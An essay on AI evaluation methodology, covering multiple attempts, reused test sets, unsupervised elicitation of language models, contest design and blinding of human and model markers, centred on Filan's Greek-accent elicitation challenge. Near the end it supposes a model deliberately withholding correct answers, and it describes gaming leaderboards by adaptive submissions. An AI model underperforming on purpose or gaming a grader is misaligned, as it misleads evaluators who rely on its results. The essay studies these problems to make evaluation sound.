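Twenty people with one try each raise the same problem as one person with twenty tries. If 20 independent entries each have a 2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If each person gets five independent tries with the same 2% chance, it rises to 87%. At least one success is then likely even with methods that fail 98% of the time, so the evaluator has to report the number of entries along with the number of successes.

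Real entries are rarely independent. Three answers in Filan's thread had the same eleven wrong accents, so his 20 or so submissions gave the model far fewer than 20 separate chances. If all the entries were identical, the chance of a success would still be 2%.

Researchers who ask a model the same question repeatedly face the same choice about what to count. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, the best of ten models solved 44 questions with one attempt at each. Nine days later, the researchers gave three models 20 attempts per question, and the best solved 75. They warn against comparing the two results directly, because the models and their access to tools also changed. But repeated runs of the same model differed substantially, so some of the increase probably came from the extra attempts.

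### Choosing a rule

| Rule | What participants learn during the test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One try | Nothing they can use on the same task | A careless slip can sink a good method |
| Capped tries | At most log₂(k + 1) bits from k tries, if they stop at the first success | The evaluator does some of the choosing |
| Unlimited tries | As much as they have the patience to find out | A success may come from elimination |
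| Delayed verdicts | Nothing until everyone has finished | Nobody can correct a misunderstanding |
| No verdicts | Nothing | Participants cannot challenge the marking |

A one-try rule can count a participant's setup mistake as the model's failure. It would have done so for Filan's first run of Opus 4.7, which didn't use adaptive thinking. A practice exercise on an unrelated subject lets participants find such mistakes beforehand. The evaluator can give full feedback on the exercise because its answers contain no information about the real task.

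Delayed verdicts work well when many people enter over a long period. The Ramanujan Machine project (2026) used them in a contest where AI systems tried to find formulas for mathematical constants. It accepted solutions from 1 July to 1 August 2026 and evaluated them after the deadline. The organisers said they did this to keep checking manageable, but the delay also prevented entrants from using verdicts to improve their answers.

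An evaluator can also change the question between attempts instead of limiting the replies. *ERBench* (2026) uses 1,000 secret formulas to test programs that try to recover a formula from data. Each time a user requests problems, the competition website permutes the formulas and generates new data from them, so that repeated requests don't reveal the answers. This is harder with a passage of Greek, because the evaluator would have to write a new exercise for each attempt.

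For a challenge like Filan's, a reasonable compromise would be to let each participant submit up to five answers, ranked by confidence, and to give no verdicts until the end. The evaluator could then report how often the first choice was right and how often any of the five was. The first figure is the one that matters to someone who can't check the answer.

### What is known about reused test sets

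Machine learning competitions have faced this problem for years, because entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. Suppose an evaluator lets participants answer the same 100 true-or-false questions repeatedly and reports the percentage correct each time. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 101 sets of random answers, then reverses every answer in each set that scored below 50%, which brings the average score to about 54%. If the participant then submits the majority answer to each question, this final set will score about 79% on average, yet the participant has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

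Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015). They proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the same entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. They proved that the error in the leading scores then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if entrants base each submission on the scores they have already seen.

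Cynthia Dwork and colleagues reached a related result in *The reusable holdout* (2015). An analyst has training data and can ask questions about a second, hidden set, the holdout, only through a program. If the two sets give nearly the same result, the program returns the result from the training data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout's result with random noise added. The holdout stays reliable for a very large number of questions, provided that only a limited number of them produce a difference above the threshold. That limit grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size.

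A test set can stay reliable through heavy reuse if each reply reveals little, but there is no such guarantee when the replies are exact scores. The danger is smaller in practice than the attack suggests. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, perhaps because most entrants are trying to solve the problem rather than exploit the leaderboard.

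These theorems are about averages over many examples, so they do not give Filan a safe number of tries for his one exercise.

### Deciding when to stop

Verdicts can also enter an experiment with no outside participants if the researchers' own program uses the correct answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found this in some earlier studies that had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. The program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched, so the review could fix wrong answers but could never change right ones.

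With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Huang and colleagues removed the correct answers and had the model review every answer, its score fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds.

On a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% with help from the correct answers. Much of that gain needs no reasoning. Someone who is told which answers are wrong and guesses twice among the remaining options for each question will correct half of the wrong answers on average, which would raise the score to 87.9%.

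Those results are about models from 2023, and the paper's title no longer describes the leading models. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes the model learning during such training to stop and reconsider its own steps. Tsui also found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot for their own mistakes.

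Such models use correct answers during training but do not need them to work on a new problem, so a user without an answer key still benefits from that training. The objection to consulting the key during the test still applies to any model.

### Methods that see no labels

Some researchers have tried to remove the person altogether. They give the model a set of statements, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and have it label each one true or false without showing it any correct labels.

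Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for a set of labels that fit together, according to the model, and scores each candidate set D as follows:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label when shown all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the program could get a high score by giving every statement the same label.

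The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally even if the score falls, which helps it recover from a poor start. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

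On GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method worked as well as training on the correct labels. It also matched correct labels when the model had to judge which of two blog posts a man had written, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for human annotators.

Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they checked whether correct labels had slipped in. They copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. Both precautions could be useful to an evaluator.

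They also built a task on which the method had to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can find a distinction that already comes naturally to the model, but it can't discover what a particular evaluator has in mind.

### Three harder kinds of data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data makes unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. In those data sets, truth is often the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built data sets that lack each of these properties.

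During training, the methods could not use the correct labels for the task, the proportion of true examples or any information about misleading features. They fall into three groups:

- **Prompting:** In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, sees its own labels as worked examples, and labels the data again over several rounds.
- **Probes without labels:** A probe is a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a truth score. The researchers record this activity for each statement twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false". Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains the probe to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the two versions differ most.
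- **Easy-to-hard probes:** The researchers train a probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then apply it to the harder task.

They also tried combining these approaches and pooling many probes.

The comparisons included baselines that should do badly, such as a probe pointing in a random direction and worked examples with random labels. These baselines show what a method would score without finding anything. The comparisons also included ceilings, which are versions of the methods that receive the correct labels and act as positive controls.

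Some of the results below are AUROC scores. On the computer-command task, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Difficulty | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something is more noticeable than truth | Pick the correct one of two mathematics solutions when the prompt says a professor supports one of them, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
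| Nearly all training examples are of one kind | Tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, with 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller |
| Some questions have no correct answer | Judge mathematics solutions mixed with political opinions | Some methods exceeded 0.8 on the mathematics, but all were about as confident about the opinions |

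The size of the loss depended on the distraction. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' scores by less than five points, and a change of tense lowered them by less than two. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion simply stands out more to the model.

The methods failed worse on real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except pooled PCA probes sorted the statements by whether they leaned left or right. Filan's participants had a similar difficulty, because the word chosen for each gap was much more noticeable than its accent.

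In the mixed test of mathematics and politics, the researchers measured what share of the variation in truth scores came from the mathematics. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike. It should be much higher for a good method, which would be sure about mathematics and undecided about opinions, but no method reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains some of these failures. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

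In one contrary result, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect mathematics solutions did as well as or better than those trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Probes trained only on correct solutions did worse.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how a current reasoning model would do. The tests with political statements and one-sided training data still raise a problem with using such a method where no labels exist, because nothing in its output would show that it had learned the wrong feature.

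### Where labels still entered

Canavan and colleagues withheld the correct labels during training, but they used labels in two decisions about the probes.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a probe reads only one of them. The researchers chose the layer on which CCS performed best on the ordinary GSM8K data, a choice that required the correct labels.

The other decision was about the probe's sign. A probe trained without labels can separate true statements from false ones, but it can't show which group is which. The researchers chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, which also requires labels. If a probe ranked true statements above false ones only 40% of the time, they would reverse it and report 0.60, so no probe could score below 0.5.

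The sign is only one bit for each probe, much like a single verdict from Filan, but the wrong sign can make an otherwise useful method get nearly everything backwards. Someone without labels would need another way to choose the sign, perhaps using a few statements they already know to be true.

This help strengthens the paper's main conclusion, because most of the unsupervised probes failed despite it. The successes are harder to interpret, because an AUROC of 0.8 reached by choosing the sign from labels is not quite what a user without labels would get. The comparison with random probes is still fairly sound, since the researchers chose those probes' signs in the same way.

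### Scoring a method on a task nobody has seen

Filan has suggested a design that avoids most of the problems with verdicts. Participants submit a prompt or a scaffold instead of an answer, and the evaluator runs each entry on a second, private exercise. A participant could try hundreds of prompts on the public exercise without directly learning anything about the answers to the private one.

This is also harder to pass than the original challenge, because the method has to work again on new text and a participant can't pass by stumbling on one correct passage. Filan thought holding the exercise in private and running other people's scaffolds would be a lot of work, and he did not do it.

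Participants normally improve a method by testing it on practice tasks with known answers, but in this design the answers would reveal that the accents were the problem. To keep the test blind, the evaluator would have to withhold the answers to the public exercise too.

### The equational-theories challenge

A much larger contest has tested the held-out part of this design. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Damek Davis launched it with the SAIR Foundation on 14 March 2026. Tao (2026) set out the rules of its first stage in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge – Equational Theories*.

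The problems concern magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇ here, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. Each problem gives two equations and asks whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, x ◇ x = x does not imply x ◇ y = y ◇ x. If a ◇ b always equals a on the set {0, 1}, the first equation holds, but the second fails because 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1. An earlier project of Tao's had settled about 22 million such problems.

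According to Tao, small, cheap language models answer these questions correctly about half the time, no better than chance. A suitable prompt raises their accuracy to 55–60%. Contestants had until 20 April to write a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes to raise it further. They could practise on 1,200 public problems, and the organisers then scored the sheets on private problems.

The contestants were not blind in Filan's sense, since the answers to the 22 million problems were public, but they didn't know which problems the organisers would use. The size limit stopped them from including all the answers, which would take about 2.75 megabytes at one bit each, roughly 275 times the space allowed.

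Scores on the public problems show why the private ones were necessary. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026), a contestant's account, lists 13 entries with results on two public sets of hard problems, hard2 and hard3. One entry scored 99.0% on hard2 but 56.3% on hard3, exactly what the model scored on hard3 with no cheat sheet. Another, which its author named "hard3_overfitted", scored 81.3% on hard3 and 51.0% on hard2.

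Cázares tried more than 40 prompts over five weeks, most of them on about 50 problems. Trying many prompts on few problems makes the best one look better than it is. If 40 prompts each had a true accuracy of 65% and each was tested on a different set of 50 problems, the top score would be about 80% by luck alone. He retested his leading prompts on 400 problems, and the best scored 79.25%. That prompt scored 55.5% on the organisers' benchmark, slightly worse than using no prompt. A simpler prompt scored 71.8% in his own test and 65.3% on the benchmark, so his own results had led him to prefer the worse prompt.

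Cázares attributes the difference between the scores to a different mix of problems, but this is uncertain because both scores are labelled hard3, and the official run also used a different hosting company and a higher limit on output length. He says the official sample had 20 problems, but no score out of 20 equals 55.5%. These scores were also not the final results, which came from the private problems.

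*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* (Saha, 2026) reports one contestant's final results. His cheat sheet has the model check both equations against nine magmas and answer "false" only if one of the magmas satisfies the first equation but not the second. It averaged 57.7% across three models and three levels of difficulty, which put Saha 85th among 1,061 participants. Scores varied widely by model. On the hardest problems, Gemma 4 31B scored 65.8%, GPT-OSS 120B 49.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 31.7%, while on the normal problems GPT-OSS did best and Gemma worst.

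The average is modest for 85th place, although Tao (2026) wrote in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge* that the first stage had produced several effective cheat sheets with reasonable accuracy. He had planned to advance the top 1,000 entries, which would have eliminated only about 6% of those on the leaderboard.

According to SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge — Equational Theories — Stage 2*, contestants in the second stage submitted a program that had to support each answer with a proof or a counterexample written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. In one version of the contest, the program had up to an hour per problem and could send an attempt to the automatic judge, read the error message and try again.

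In the first stage, each answer was either true or false, so a single verdict on a problem would have revealed the correct answer. In the second stage, a rejection shows only that the submitted proof fails. An accepted proof is valid however many attempts came before it, so the organisers didn't need to limit verdicts to protect the result. This approach, like Kambhampati's remedy of using a program as the verifier, works only for tasks where a program can check the whole answer.

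The final problems were again private. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, reports that his program solved 199 of 200 and came sixth. It searches for proofs and counterexamples by conventional methods, with a language model only as an optional fallback. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) reports that another entry solved every public problem it attempted on the organisers' test site without calling a language model. The second stage therefore gave good evidence about the programs, but a program could have scored highly without getting anything out of a language model.

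## Who marks the answers, and what should they not know?

A program can check a Lean proof, so nobody has to decide how strictly to mark it. Filan had to make that decision for his challenge, and it determined the outcome. Three answers posted under *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* fill the gaps with the same words as a fully correct answer and differ only in their eleven wrong accents. A marker who ignored accents would have passed all three. The default answer from Opus 4.6 would probably have passed too, leaving nothing to elicit.

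### The dispute over accents

At least one person thought Filan's standard was unfair. In their view, the natural way to do a fill-in-the-blanks exercise is to put the right word in each gap without changing details as small as its accents.

Filan replied that other exercises in the same textbook require students to change a word to fit its sentence, for example by putting a noun into another case. He added that Opus 4.6 changed some of the accents, so it was not simply copying words from the list.

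The first reply is good evidence of what the textbook's author intended, but participants could see only this one exercise. The second reply shows that Opus 4.6 did not consistently follow the objector's reading either. The missing accents on some verbs in the printed passage are better evidence than either reply. Filan's ruling was therefore right for a challenge that asked for Greek without errors, but he added that wording the day after the challenge opened.

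Participants could not easily work out the standard for themselves. One knew too little Greek to understand the task. They asked why the number of gaps didn't match the number of words in the list, and whether the equals sign and the male and female symbols were hints. Another wrote a prompt that explained "grammar" as such things as gender, singular and plural, which would have steered the model away from accents. When somebody asked how to check Claude's answers before submitting them, Filan replied that "the whole point is you sort of can't".

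Participants who cannot see what is being marked also cannot notice mistakes in the marking. For example, Filan's requirement of Attic Greek remained in place for ten days, although a perfectly completed passage would have failed it.

### Fixing the key before entries arrive

Filan was a beginner himself, so an independent expert could have helped him before he published the challenge. The expert should do the exercise without seeing the evaluator's key, and the two can then compare answers. Where they differ, one of them has made a mistake or the blank has more than one right answer.

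The answer key should list every acceptable alternative. In one sentence of Filan's exercise, most posted answers use the word for "number" where ChatGPT used "letter". Another participant offered a second version that begins "Α is a neuter letter". Without a list, an evaluator has to judge such answers after seeing who submitted them.

A single reference answer is even riskier when the questions are open-ended. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated answers from ten models on a five-point scale for how faithfully each followed one expert-checked reference. Eight of the models averaged below 2. The researchers warn that an answer with a low rating departs from the reference but may still be valid. The ratings therefore can't show how many answers were wrong.

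The evaluator also has to set how strict the marking will be without revealing what makes the task hard. If Filan had announced that accents counted, everyone would have known to check them. He could instead have set a general standard, such as text that a professional proofreader of Ancient Greek would leave unchanged. The evaluator could keep the detailed marking scheme secret until the end, protected by the same kind of hash as the answer. The evaluator could also report separate scores for words and accents, so that readers who agree with the objector can judge the result by their own standard.

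### What to hide from the marker

What the marker knows hardly matters when an answer key determines every mark, as was nearly the case in Filan's exercise. But marking an essay, a diagnosis or an explanation requires judgement, so the marker's expectations can affect the result.

A marker who knows which model wrote an answer may expect more from a newer model. Knowing the condition, such as whether the prompt was plain or elaborate, can have the same effect. A marker who knows the hypothesis may try to guess the condition from the text. If the marker can also see that two outputs answer the same task under different conditions, identifying the condition of one reveals the condition of the other.

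The evaluator can remove the labels, shuffle the outputs, say nothing about the expected result and give the two answers in each pair to different markers. The drawback of separating the pairs is that people often notice small differences more easily when they see two answers side by side.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used several of these blinds in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They had trained a small Gemini model on simulated patients to conduct a first psychiatric interview, taking a history and then suggesting diagnoses and a treatment plan. They compared it with the same model before this training, giving both the same prompts and tools.

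Psychiatrists played the patients in 60 pairs of text conversations. In each pair, the same psychiatrist played the same patient once with each model. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists marked the transcripts. Neither group knew which model was which.

Models often format text in recognisable ways, so the researchers gave all the transcripts the same formatting. They also removed identifying details and standardised the information about the number of turns. They did not show the markers the conversations in pairs, and different psychiatrists marked the two conversations in each pair. The trained model got the higher mark in 46 of the 60 pairs. It averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale of clinical skill, compared with 2.32 for the untrained model.

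Interview length was still a large clue to which transcripts came from the same model. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, while the untrained model took a median of 8 and never more than 17. After marking a few transcripts, a psychiatrist could easily have sorted them into two kinds, even without knowing which kind came from the trained model.

The researchers checked whether the trained model's advantage was larger where the difference in interview length was larger. They found a correlation of 0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero. This is only partly reassuring, because a marker who recognised the trained model might have raised all its marks by about the same amount, regardless of interview length.

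The researchers could have asked the markers to guess which model had conducted each interview. If the guesses were no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. The researchers could also have had other psychiatrists mark the diagnosis and treatment plan from a description of the case, without seeing the conversation. Cutting the transcripts to equal length would not have been a good solution, since asking more questions was probably a large part of what the model had learned.

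Only one psychiatrist marked each transcript, so the study couldn't measure how well the markers agreed. In any one pair, the marks may differ partly because one psychiatrist was stricter than the other. These differences in strictness should roughly cancel out over 60 pairs if strict markers were no more likely to mark one model's transcripts than the other's.

### Answers hidden in the marking instructions

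Marking instructions can also bias the marks when the marker is a language model. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models that can read images recognise intentions as people do. In one task, the models saw frames from silent animations of two triangles. In some animations, one triangle seems to coax or mock the other.

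Each model described what was happening in the animation. Three other language models then marked the description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the animation. The researchers compared these marks with published scores for groups of people.

At first, the marking prompt included the average human score for each animation. A marker given that number may mark closer to it, which would mean partly comparing the human scores with themselves. The researchers found the problem in an audit and removed the averages from the prompt they used for their main results. On the animations about intention, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults. If seeing the human averages had moved the marks closer to them, the models would have seemed to perform more like people than they did.

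The markers did not know which model had written a description, but they did know what each animation was supposed to show. The human raters in the original procedure knew this too, and a marker probably needs it to judge whether a description fits. A marker may not need it to judge how much intention a description attributes to the triangles, since the wording should be enough. An evaluator could have one marker score intention without knowing the storyline and another score fit while knowing it.

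The evaluator can check each item in the marking instructions by asking whether the marker needs it to apply the criteria. The marker doesn't need the model's name or the average human score. If the evaluator discovers after marking has begun that such information has leaked, the same answers should be marked again without it. The difference between the two rounds then shows how much the information affected the marks.

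### Measuring what a marker misses

Blinding removes some sources of bias, but a blinded marker can still be careless or know too little. In the triangle study, the researchers tested for this in advance by giving their markers 14 descriptions that people had already scored, and the markers came within half a point of the human scores. The researchers did not measure how well the markers agreed with people on the models' answers.

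In a more realistic test, the evaluator mixes outputs with known errors into the real submissions without telling the marker which ones they are or how many there are. These outputs can come from the known-error baseline, and the evaluator should again include some correct answers.

Suppose there are 100 real answers to mark. The evaluator adds 30 answers with a known mistake and 20 correct ones. The marker passes 6 of the 30 wrong answers, a miss rate of 20%, and rejects 1 of the 20 correct ones, or 5%. The marker also passes 30 of the 100 real answers. If p is the proportion of real answers that are correct, then:

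0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.30

This gives a p of about 0.13. Only about 13 of the real answers are likely to be correct, and about 17 of the 30 that passed are wrong. An evaluator who trusted the marker would have reported more than twice the true success rate.

Thirty planted mistakes are too few to correct a marker's total precisely. If the marker misses 6 of the 30, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. At 10%, about 24 of the real answers would be correct. At 37%, the marker would be expected to pass more than 30 answers even if every real answer were wrong. Showing that a marker is unreliable therefore takes far fewer planted mistakes than estimating how many real answers are correct.

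Planted answers should also contain as few mistakes as the best submissions are likely to have, because an answer with many mistakes is easier to catch. Suppose a marker overlooks any given wrong accent 30% of the time, independently of the others. The marker would overlook all eleven in a typical answer from Filan's thread about 2 times in a million, but would pass an answer with a single wrong accent, like Gemini's, 30% of the time.

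A second marker helps if the two tend to miss different errors. Two independent markers who each miss 20% of wrong answers will both miss only 4%. If neither has learned the accent rules, the second adds almost nothing.

### Automatic and expert marking

The 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad allowed a direct comparison of automatic and expert marking. Contestants are secondary-school students who work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. In 2026 there were 255 participants, of whom 14 won gold medals (International Linguistics Olympiad, *Bucharest 2026*, 2026).

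In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the English version of that year's five individual problems. The problems were unpublished, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. In the weeks before the students' contest, groups of jurors had written a marking scheme for each problem, with separate points for the answers and for the explanation of the rules.

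Members of the official jury marked the answers of five AI systems with the same schemes. They received printouts that did not name the models, and at least two jurors marked each problem independently. A spreadsheet flagged every criterion on which the jurors differed. They settled nearly all the differences by discussion, and the jury chair decided a couple.

The automatic score combined two measures. Exact match counts the answers that are identical to a reference, while chrF gives partial credit for shared sequences of characters. The researchers multiplied the two averages and took the square root. Both scores below are out of 100:

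| System | Jury | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models, chosen with the reference solutions | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Top entry in a public contest for small models | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Entry ranked 11th in that contest | 2.5 | 14.6 |

Both methods ranked the systems the same way, but the automatic score made the weak ones look much better than the jury did. A wrong answer can share many characters with the right one, especially if the model copies words from the question. The automatic score also left out explanations, where strong systems earned points and weak ones often wrote nonsense. The matching order is only modest evidence for automatic marking, because there were just five systems and they differed widely in ability.

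Automatic marking also depended heavily on layout. The program compared answers with the references line by line, so one missing line could cause every later answer in a list to be marked wrong. When the researchers added software to clean up the answers, the score for the same Opus 4.8 output rose from 61.0 to 75.1. Gemini's score rose from 49.6 to 56.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 52.2.

The cleaning therefore moved Gemini ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the researchers chose the top two of these larger models for the jury, this formatting decision determined which of the two models the experts marked. The researchers had tuned their extraction software on older puzzles, but they describe the rules for repairing these models' answers as post hoc.

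Filan's exercise would have had the same problem on a smaller scale. Some of the posted answers use a straight apostrophe where others use a curly one, and the Gemini answer numbers its sentences. A program that compared whole passages character by character could reject a correct answer for either reason. It would be safer to extract the 24 gaps and compare only those, and to test the program on correct answers in several layouts before the challenge opens.

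The jurors also noticed things that the automatic score could not show. In a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini used a wrong theory of how the words were formed in the earlier questions, but gave the right one when a later question asked about it directly. This resembles Opus 4.6's trouble with accents, since both models could work out the rule but did not apply it where it was needed. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation for each question, which may have contributed to the inconsistency.

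The models may have lost some marks because of an unstated standard, as with Filan's accents. The jurors gave no credit for an example sentence in place of a rule, a convention that contestants can learn from past solutions. The models were prompted to summarise their analysis and use tables or diagrams, but the prompt did not include this convention.

The blinding had one important gap, because the jurors knew that no student had written the AI answers, which they marked separately in the week after the students' contest. Sánchez and colleagues report that Opus 4.8's score would have earned a gold medal and fourth place. It was 9.5 points above the lowest gold-medal score, so a little leniency would not change the medal. Gemini was only 2.1 points above the lowest silver-medal score, so its medal is less certain. To hide which answers came from AI, the organisers would have had to copy them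 out by hand and mix them with the students' papers. Even then, the jurors might have recognised them by their wordiness.

The psychiatric study shows that automatic and expert markers can agree on the overall result but disagree about individual cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the same 120 transcripts as the psychiatrists and preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 pairs, while the psychiatrists preferred it in 46. The two agreed in only 41 pairs, fewer than the 43 or so expected by chance given those totals, and they never both preferred the untrained model. An evaluator could have used either marker to choose the better model, but could not have used Gemini's marks to find the cases in which the psychiatrists thought the training had failed.

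Gemini 3.1 Pro had also supplied the rewards during training, so the trained model had learned to produce what that marker scored highly. On a larger set of simulated interviews, Schmidgall and colleagues repeated the marking with a model from OpenAI. The trained model still did better, but its advantage fell from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same circularity can arise in an elicitation test even when no model is trained. A participant might generate 50 answers, ask Claude to choose the best one, and then submit it to an evaluator who also marks with Claude. Claude would then be likely to give the chosen answer a high mark, even if it contained mistakes that Claude tends to overlook. Since participants may use whatever models the rules allow, the evaluator should have a person or a program with a checked key make the final decision.

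## What do a success and a failure each show?

Even when the marker judges every answer correctly, a successful submission shows only that the model produced one correct output. People often want to conclude much more from it, for example that the model knows Ancient Greek or that AI can do original mathematics. Several claims lie between the output and such a conclusion, and each needs further evidence:

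| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This output is correct | A sound answer key or proof checker, and a record that the named model produced the output |
| The model can produce it repeatedly | Several runs with the same prompt and settings, all of them counted |
| The model can do so without informed help | Prompts, a stopping rule and a choice of final answer that come from people or programs without the answer |
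| The method works on other tasks | Success on held-out tasks, with the method fixed beforehand |
| The model has the general ability | Success across a representative range of tasks and formats, with contamination ruled out as far as possible |

An evaluator can have evidence for a later claim but not for an earlier one. For example, a blinded participant might get the right answer once and never again, which would be a success without informed help but not a repeatable one.

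A failure shows much less than a success. One correct output shows that a model can produce it, but no number of wrong outputs proves that it can't, because an untried method might work. A failure is mainly evidence against the method, at the budget and settings the participant used. Failures are good evidence that the model lacks the ability only when many different methods fail and the evaluator has reason to think that at least some would have worked if the model had it.

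### How far Filan's results go

Filan's evidence about Opus 4.6 establishes little beyond the first claim. One participant, who already knew the answer, got a fully correct passage from the model. Filan did not say how many runs this took or whether the same prompts worked again. No blinded participant succeeded, so nothing supports the third claim. The little evidence on the fourth claim is discouraging, since another person who had learned the answer still couldn't build a scaffold for similar problems.

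The positive control is relevant to the fifth claim. Opus 4.6 translated the passage from English with all the accents right, which suggests that it can accent Greek outside this exercise, but this was a single passage of very simple sentences. The best evidence of the ability comes from a different task than the one the participants failed.

### What twenty failures rule out

Suppose that 20 people each make one independent try with Opus 4.6, and that every try has the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

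(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Zero successes in 20 tries would rule out a success rate above about 14%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. A method with a lower rate could still be useful, and one that worked a tenth of the time would fail all 20 tries in about 12% of cases. To bring the bound below 1%, an evaluator would need 299 tries with no successes.

Filan's results do not support even the 14% bound, because some participants used other models, as the comments under *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* show. If only 12 submissions had used Opus 4.6, the bound would be 22%.

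The near-identical answers in the thread suggest that the submissions were not independent either, and some people submitted more than once. If 20 submissions carried only as much information as five independent ones, the bound would rise to about 45%.

The tries also differed. One person pasted in Filan's own text and added "can you do it ?", while Greenblatt used his $100 orchestrator. When independent tries have different chances of success, the 14% bound applies only to the average chance. If nineteen methods had no chance and the twentieth had a 95% chance, all twenty would still fail 5% of the time. The calculation therefore can't rule out that one participant had a good method and bad luck.

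Filan's explanation of the failures is more informative than their number. Opus 4.6 hardly ever checked accents and never got some of them right, so the next hundred people who tried double-checking or choosing among many attempts would probably fail too. But these problems are no reason to expect someone who tried translation to fail.

A wrong answer also doesn't show why the model failed. In *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Filan calls the episode an "alignment failure", because people could not get the model to do something it was capable of. He also calls it a "capabilities failure", and he saw no need to suppose that Claude was scheming against anyone. But a model that deliberately withheld the right accents could have produced the same passage. To determine whether the failure was deliberate, an evaluator would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning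 or its behaviour on related tasks.

### The success that came after the answer

The participant who got the correct passage from Opus 4.6 already knew the answer, so the run was not blind. But they gave the model no obvious hints, which makes the run better evidence than one in which someone points out a wrong accent.

Knowledge of the answer could have influenced the choice of prompts, the decision to stop, and the choice of which run to report. Someone who knows that the mistakes are tiny marks has a reason to demand extreme strictness in the prompts. The decision to stop is in question because Filan says that the model "eventually" got the answer right. A reader of the transcript can look for influence on the prompts, but its wording would not show influence on the other two choices.

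A follow-up could remove most of this doubt with little effort. The participant would write down the prompts and a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the answer, such as three further rounds of review. Someone who knows no Greek would then run the procedure 20 times and submit every final answer. If 12 were right, the procedure would be repeatable on this exercise, and the result couldn't be due to someone recognizing the right answer.

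The participant would still have chosen the procedure after learning what was wrong, so the evaluator would have to try it on other tasks whose hidden difficulties the participant does not know. Another exercise on Greek accents would show whether the prompts work on new text. A task with a quite different difficulty would show whether pressure to be strict and keep going is useful in general or only suited this task.

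Canavan and colleagues found that elicitation methods which did well on the usual data sets often failed when something other than truth was the most noticeable feature, which is a reason not to skip that step.

### Why did Opus 4.7 succeed?

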